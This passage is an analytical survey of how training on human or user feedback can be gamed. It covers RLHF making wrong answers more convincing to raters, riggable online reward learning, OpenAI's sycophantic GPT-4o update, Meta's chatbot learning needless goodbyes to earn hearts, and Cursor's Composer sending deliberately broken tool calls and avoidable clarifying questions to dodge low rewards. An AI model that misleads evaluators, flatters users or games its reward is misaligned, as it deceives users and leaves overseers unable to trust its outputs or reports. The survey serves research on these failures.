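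The comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on the original data, but only 67% of the time on answers from online policies. Wu found that mistakes on close comparisons do the most damage. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. An online loop may therefore come to depend on the comparisons where rater mistakes do the most damage. Ordinary checks may miss the problem, since reversing a random 10% of labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

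### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Human raters can make mistakes, unlike the gold model in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, which defines what counts as good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes raters' mistakes more frequent, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, Llama-2-7B read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged about 34.

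All three training runs used automated rewards instead of live human raters. One question-answering run used a task-specific reward model fitted to earlier human verdicts on answers and arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. In a pilot, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

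People then judged outputs from the models before and after training, using 250 problems per task, without knowing which model had produced each output. For questions, 35 raters from the freelance platform Upwork had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments. An output counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident in it.

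| Training run | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any run. The false-positive rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the difficulty of the failed problems cannot explain the increase. The raters did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

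The raters' comments help explain why. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained version supplied plausible statistics, chose quotations that seemed to support its answer, argued consistently for one side, and made subtler reasoning errors.

The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one case, the program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed a rater's first test.

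In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase in the main runs.

### A corrected rerun and later evidence

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) identifies a serious flaw in the question-answering runs. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The policy received a passage cut to fit a 482-token limit. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to settle the question. The policy usually had no way to find the right answer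 and faced no penalty for a wrong one, so it could improve its score only by sounding better. In reruns of the original code, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used the general reward model, but with the newer Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. They then kept the other changes but withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to depend on details of the set-up.

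Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates people who lack the time to check a long document. The second point is partly convincing, since many real raters can't verify what they read. But it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the passage, which it needed to score well honestly.

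Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human measurements, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training still stands. Their critique undermines the claim that a normal RLHF pipeline would produce an effect of this size. It weakens the programming result less. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In that run, a policy trained on a shallow check learned to pass the shallow checks that people use.

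Later work found that approval and misleading language rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers became about 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric 6.1% more common. Literally true but misleading statements and unverified claims each rose by about 4%. These figures don't establish that the misleading language caused the higher ratings, since training may have changed other qualities that evaluators liked.

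These results don't show what happens when raters update the reward during training, because Wen and colleagues' raters judged the models after training and their verdicts never went back into it. If they had, the raters might have noticed the invented statistics, warned one another and taught the next reward model to penalize them. They might also have made the problem worse. In the false-positive test with the general reward model, they approved about 70% of the wrong answers, so training on those verdicts would have rewarded most of the mistakes. To tell these outcomes apart, an experiment would need to feed human labels back over several rounds and measure correctness separately.

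### Learning a reward while acting on it

An agent that acts on what it has learned while still learning what to value can optimize the human feedback itself. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give two conditions that a safe learning process should meet. They describe the process by P(R | h), the probability it assigns to each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations.

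A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift the reward function it expects to learn. Formally, the average of the reward functions weighted by P(R | h), averaged again over the histories that a policy π may produce, must be the same for every π from any point in the history onward.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions merely help it find out those facts. If μ stands for a possible world, this means

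P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The first factor lies outside the agent's control. The second is the agent's belief about which world it is in, updated by ordinary inference. Averaged over all possible histories, this belief equals the agent's starting belief, whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a weaker form of the converse. If we allow a large enough set of possible worlds, then for any unriggable process we can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function and the same best behavior.

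The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to value and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who learns to value banking gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, while a child who learns to value medicine gets 1 for becoming a doctor.

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent instead independently names either career with equal probability, the chance of each answer is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the result.

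Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother yields 10 and asking the father yields 1, so the process is riggable: the child picks the value by picking whom to ask. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

An agent can also gain by avoiding feedback. In a grid-world version, each move costs 0.1 and both parents would say doctor if asked. An agent that asks neither parent stays evenly split between the two careers. It goes straight for the banker's money because it expects a reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the father first would give it only 0.7. By the standard the parents would have set, its actual reward is −0.1.

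Unriggability does not rule out all manipulation, because it constrains only the average. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess player plays white or black, and the player is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the player can reverse the reward so that it earns points by losing, and it does so because losing on purpose is far easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because white and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded.

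### Whether online RLHF meets either condition

Ordinary online RLHF is both riggable and influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Online RLHF would be uninfluenceable if raters had settled preferences and the reward model drew ideal statistical conclusions from their choices. Choosing which answers to show them would then be harmless, because each comparison would only reveal a preference they already had. In practice, persuasive answers can influence raters, and a reward model fitted to limited data makes different mistakes depending on which answers the data includes. Even an uninfluenceable process could learn the wrong thing, because raters with stable preferences may still prefer answers that are confident but wrong.

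A process can be riggable without rewarding rigging. Armstrong and colleagues' agent takes into account how its values will change when it plans. By contrast, the standard RLHF update credits an answer only with its present score, so an answer gets no extra credit for making raters fonder of flattery. Those raters can still score later flattering answers higher, and training then reinforces those answers. A model that is aware of its training could also choose its outputs to steer the update.

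Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent pursues the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize whatever someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but this no longer helps it. Using fixed preference data collected from the starting model's answers comes close to this, but it rules out the repairs that fresh labels make possible.

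## Training ChatGPT on users' thumbs up and down in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Unlike paid raters, who follow a developer's instructions and usually have little personal stake in the advice they judge, chatbot users rate answers about their own work and problems, choosing when to rate and by what standard.

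### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The software developer Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

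In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared by April 30, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second, more technical account on May 2, it says the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

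OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it does so broadly. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or compares the model with one trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

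A small calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the primary signal puts an accurate reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while the thumbs signal puts the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the accurate reply leads by

1 − 3w

With w at 0.2, accuracy still leads by 0.4. Suppose another change, such as new training data, reduces the lead by 0.5. That change alone would leave accuracy ahead by 0.5, but with both changes flattery would lead by 0.1, and training would favor it.

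OpenAI had already used user ratings before April 2025. The first account describes teaching models with thumbs ratings as normal practice. Sources at the company had also told the news site VentureBeat that a GPT-4o update of August 2024 was based on user feedback. The change in April 2025 was apparently in the form or strength of the signal.

### What the tests missed

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy.

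OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's measures include thumbs ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The users in the test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI launched it because of these positive signals, despite the testers' unease, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

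The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' ratings. The expert testers judged by a different standard, so their doubts were informative.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and would let users choose among several default personalities.

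### Which routes the incident demonstrates

The evidence is clearest for evaluator error at the release stage, where test users approved of a version that OpenAI decided days later was too sycophantic to keep. The same error probably affected training, since people who like flattery in a test presumably also reward it with a thumbs up, but the only evidence for this is OpenAI's own judgment. It is less clear why problems surfaced so quickly after launch if test users were content. Perhaps a flattering answer pleases the person who receives it but looks absurd once thousands of people compare their answers, which a thumbs rating cannot capture.

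The A/B result helped decide which version of the model shipped, and the version that ships writes the answers that users rate next. This selection is much weaker than a reward signal, because a release decision gives one yes or no for a whole model, while a reward scores every answer in training.

The model's behavior could have affected which answers users rated, but OpenAI has published nothing to show that it did. Users choose whether to rate an answer, and they usually do so before they know the consequences of its advice. Someone whose business failed after following ChatGPT's advice is unlikely to scroll back through months of conversations to press thumbs down. OpenAI does not report what share of answers users rated, or whether flattery changed that share. The incident also does not show whether a model can learn through training to single out users who reward flattery, which researchers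 have tested with simulated users.

There is no sign that the model corrupted the record of users' ratings. It could have changed how users rated answers, because people return to ChatGPT and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But the sycophantic version lasted only a few days, and nobody has shown that it changed how its users rated later answers.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

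Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on "love" reactions, hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When hearts' share of a new user's first-day activity was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher.

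The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million conversations, chosen so that 10% of the final messages had one. They kept messages without a heart as negative examples, so an answer that a user disliked got the same label as one that a user was happy with but didn't rate.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in heart reactions in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. However, the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

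They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts varied. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and the software trained it on the one with the best score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
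|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The gains were small in absolute terms, since a 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers became more cheerful but not longer.

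The farewells are a clear case of feedback gaming. People often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model treated a sign that a conversation was ending as a sign that the answer was good. By ending conversations, the model may also have brought about the point at which real users send hearts.

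Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only in the aggressive version, and they recommend tuning the weights to limit such behavior. But the moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, so a lower weight reduced the gaming without removing it. Han and colleagues also suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but leave this to future work.

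The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the experiment is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's accounts that the user signal caused the changes. Helpfulness fell as that weight rose, which fits OpenAI's view that added signals can weaken a primary one. But the result only partly supports OpenAI's explanation, because the researchers did not measure sycophancy, and cheerfulness and needless farewells are different from endorsing a bad plan.

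### How a system can change the people who rate it

Unlike a frozen reward model, users may change as they receive a model's answers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm's own behavior causes in the data it later receives. Like the recommender that Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe, a system that predicts clicks on news can gain by making its users easier to predict. It can do this by changing what people like (evaluator change) or by driving away those who are hard to predict (selection).

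Training that rewards an algorithm only for the present step normally keeps it from learning to exploit such a shift. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so "hidden" in that case, and show that a seemingly innocent change to the training method can reveal it.

Their simplest test has a program predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. Programs with ordinary training almost never guessed high. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often guessed high.

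The main experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article on top, and the user clicks on something. Two things then change:

loyalty of this user type: g → g + 0.03 · W

interest of this user type in the top article: W → W + 0.003

After the second update, the software rescales the user type's interests so that their overall size stays the same. Loyal types visit more often, so a type that likes what it sees returns more, and each visit strengthens its taste for whatever the recommender showed it.

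The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 copies of it, with and without a selection step every ten rounds that favored the most accurate. Selection made the recommenders more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The makeup of the user base also changed faster, and a single type of user typically dominated it after a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, those under selection caused more change in users when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below.

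The researchers built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change. It shows that choosing among systems by their results can reward changes in users even when each system learns only from immediate feedback. An A/B test also chooses among systems by their results. If a test lasts long enough for one version to make its users fonder of flattery, that version gains an advantage, even though its ordinary training never rewarded this effect. But OpenAI compares few versions, while the simulation selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps, so the selection pressure in practice is probably far weaker. It could grow with faster loops, such as Cursor's, which retrains the coding model Composer every few hours on user behavior.

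OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction. If a user regrets bad advice after a month, a long-term score can reflect that regret, while a thumbs rating misses it. But a long-term score also rewards the system for changing what satisfies the user, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy content.

### Whether people rate flattery higher

Experiments on people support the claim that flattery earns better ratings, although how much better depends on what it is compared with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other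 to treat them as the opposite. People rated the approving version's answers about 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

The alternative here was a chatbot that disapproved of whatever the person had done, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of condemnation rather than a preference for flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a better comparison, a neutral version that used a second AI step to remove any affirming language from its answers. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which one they would most like to continue with. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

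People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment, participants rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but not significantly higher for information. A thumbs up doesn't record which of these qualities prompted it, so training on it can't reward one separately from the others.

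More flattery does not always raise a model's ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the default.

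The default was already quite sycophantic. In separate tests, where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. Ratings like these would therefore penalize making the model more independent without clearly rewarding making it more agreeable than the default. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

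A study with about 50 people per version would also miss a small advantage for extra flattery. Meta needed a million prompts per version to detect its 9.7% gain in hearts. A developer who trains on ratings from hundreds of millions of users can pick up preferences too weak for a laboratory study to detect.

### Whether flattery alters later judgment

Flattery changes the evaluator only if it also affects people's later judgments. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did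 not weaken its influence.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots also made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the reverse effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, whereas validation made the conversations enjoyable. Good ratings may therefore reflect the validation rather than the one-sided facts, and a developer might be able to remove the one-sidedness without lowering ratings much.

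Other results are weaker. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people changed their stated opinion about 37% of the time, with no significant difference among the four versions. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the disapproving chatbot.

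Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. The longest experiment, also by Ibrahim and colleagues, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral version, and this feeling grew faster. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

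Participants' growing sense of being understood comes closest to showing that flattery makes people rate later flattery more highly. But their other ratings of the conversations, such as how good they felt afterwards, stayed flat or declined slightly, and one would expect those to rise if weeks of praise had made people easier to please. The design also can't separate a change in standards from growing familiarity with the chatbot, because each group kept rating its own version. To test whether the raters' standards had changed, researchers would need to have both groups rate the same new answers after the three weeks, and none of these studies did.

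## Retraining Cursor's Composer every few hours on user behavior

Composer is a coding model built into Cursor, a program for writing software. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in a developer's project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns developers' reactions into rewards and ships a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Cursor had already used this approach on Tab, its autocomplete model.

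Coding models usually learn in simulated projects. Training on real sessions avoids two problems with simulation. First, a developer can copy a computer fairly faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. Second, the model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and then tries tricks to earn more reward there, as Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, describes in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

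### From a developer's reaction to a new checkpoint

Each round begins with the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that is serving users. Software on their computers records how they respond. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint.

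Retraining every few hours keeps training on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose users dislike how many comments a checkpoint adds to their code. If Cursor kept training on that checkpoint's sessions after the model had already cut back, it would correct the same fault again, and the model might end up adding too few. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions makes such overshoot more likely.

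Live training is also noisy. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the software can compare the results. A real user's request produces one attempt, so Cursor needs large batches to see progress. The model must already be good when live training starts, since people who dislike it will stop using it and provide no feedback.

Keeping the data on-policy limits what the rewards can measure. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit causes a failure a month later, Cursor will have deployed many newer checkpoints by then, so training on that failure would no longer be on-policy.

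In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The first two results show that training moved user behavior in the intended direction. But they measure reactions similar to those the loop probably rewards, so, like the A/B test of GPT-4o, they are a poor check on whether users' reactions track quality. Waiting time is a more independent measure, although a model can also become faster by attempting less.

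### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned two ways to keep likely failures from lowering its reward. One used tool calls, the instructions it sends to other software to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. This was harder to recognize as gaming because Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous.

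The table uses invented rewards to show why both tactics increased the model's reward. A successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1, so an attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average. The baseline is 0, and an unscored response also contributes 0.

| Situation | Chance of success | Average reward for trying | Alternative | Alternative's reward before the fix | Alternative's reward after the fix |
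|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | +0.8 | Broken tool call | 0 | −1 |
| Hard task | 20% | −0.6 | Broken tool call | 0 | −1 |
| Clear request, risky edit | 30% | −0.4 | Clarifying question | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | −0.6 | Clarifying question | 0 | +0.3 |

With these rewards, before the fix, the model did best to send a broken call whenever its chance of success was below 50%, which was the case on the hard task but not the easy one. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, which makes trying the better choice on both tasks. A penalty of only 0.5 would be too small, because a broken call would still beat any attempt with less than a 25% chance of success, including an attempt at the hard task.

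Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke its calls "deliberately", but training could produce this behavior without that understanding. Some tool calls break by accident. On hard tasks, ordinary attempts usually score badly, so training makes them less likely. Training doesn't directly reward or penalize broken calls, but they become more likely as the alternatives become less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

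Clarifying questions need a more careful fix, because penalizing all of them would teach the model to guess when a request is unclear. In the table, an unnecessary question lowers the reward by 0.5 and a useful one raises it by 0.3, so the model gets the most reward by making the risky edit when the request is clear and asking when it is ambiguous. This is one possible solution. Cursor says it changed the reward function to stabilize the behavior, but doesn't explain how.

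Jackson and colleagues add that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. They don't identify the quirk, but a moving baseline could have this effect. Suppose three equally common kinds of edit receive average rewards of +0.8, +0.4 and −0.4, and the trainer subtracts the average reward of all edits, about 0.27. Training discourages only the worst kind, and the model replaces those edits with questions. This raises the average for the remaining edits to 0.6, so training starts to discourage the +0.4 edits too, even though they succeed 70% of the time. Counting questions as zeros in the average would prevent this. The baseline would then be 0.4, so the +0.4 edits would break even, and training would discourage questions because they score 0.4 below the baseline.

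Both incidents are cases of *selection of what is scored*. The indicator z was 0 for a broken tool call, and for a clarifying question it was 0 for the part of the reward that depended on edits. Neither incident required deceiving anyone, so more perceptive users would not have solved the problem. Even if a developer noticed a failed tool call and was annoyed, and Cursor's software recorded that reaction correctly, the example still would not count in training.

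The same loophole can appear in simulated training. Some developers discard attempts that exceed a length limit, so a failing attempt goes unpenalized if it runs past the limit. Cursor's report on Composer 2 cites one team that found discarding them made outputs grow too long too quickly, and another that found it helped on short and medium tasks. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept the overlong attempts in training.

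### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can target any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions or turns them into rewards. But they argue that gaming is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work are "less forgiving". They say each attempt at gaming therefore helps Cursor find a flaw in its training system.

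Some forms of cheating do depend on the simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which software deletes a feature from a working program and the model must rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file. When a developer asks for a new feature, there is usually no deleted version for the model to find.

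The argument is weaker where it relies on the reward being right. Jackson and colleagues write that "if our reward truly captures what users want", then raising it makes the model better by definition, but in both incidents the reward did not capture what users wanted. The post also doesn't credit users with exposing either problem. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through its own monitoring, and the post doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls. Monitoring also caught the cheating in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, so gaming can be detected in simulation too.

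Users are a good check when they notice a failure soon enough and their reaction affects the reward. They can easily tell when a program won't start, but they may not notice a security flaw for months. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research that found developers trust AI-written code too much, skip careful review and rate the code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

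Code that stays in a project may also be faulty. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 problems that AI-written changes had introduced into software projects, and 22.7% were still there in the latest versions, some after more than nine months. Most of the problems disappeared, which gives Cursor's argument some support, but a reward based on the first few hours could not account for problems that disappeared later. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that AI-introduced defects last longer and spread to more files when human review is shallow.

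These studies cover AI-written code in general, not Composer, but they show that a model can earn credit for an edit that persists only because nobody noticed its defect. A developer may also keep a mediocre edit because replacing it would take too much work. In both cases the signal overstates the edit's merit. This is evaluator error, and keeping the data on-policy doesn't correct it.

Live training may also change how developers evaluate Composer. Those who come to rely on it might review its work less carefully, so that more bad edits persist and earn rewards. Jackson and colleagues report no measurements that would show whether this happens. Composer might also be able to corrupt the record of a user's reactions, because it can run commands on the same computer where Cursor's software makes that record. Jackson and colleagues report no tampering, but they don't describe how Cursor protects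 these records.

### What Cursor has disclosed

All the evidence about the loop comes from Cursor, which built it. Cursor had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so the two incidents are credible, but they are only the failures it found and chose to publish. Jackson and colleagues don't say how often Composer used either tactic or how long each went unnoticed. They also don't compare live training with an equal amount of additional simulated training, so the A/B results can't show whether real users provided a better signal.

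Cursor has not disclosed the reward. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Cassano says only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. ZenML's *Reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, a summary of a discussion among Cursor's team, lists possible signals, including whether users accept edits, keep the code, switch models, or leave the product. If Cursor doesn't count users who leave, losing dissatisfied ones could make the remaining feedback look better, as with the shop owner who left before rating.

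Cursor's later work addresses some of the same behaviors outside the live loop. Its simulated training for Composer 2 penalized poor tool calls, and its tests covered ambiguous requests and questions that the model should answer without editing code. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor developed a way to correct a single mistake within a long session, since one bad tool call among hundreds would otherwise barely affect the final reward. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools and calculates what the model would have done with it. The software then trains the model to behave that way without the reminder.

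AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes a slower use of feedback. Cursor sorts users' ratings and comments by the weaknesses they reveal, so that future versions can address them. It also tests whether a model asks for clarification and accepts users' explicit decisions at the right times. A user's reaction therefore passes through human judgment before it affects the next reward, although the talk gives no evidence that this reduces gaming.

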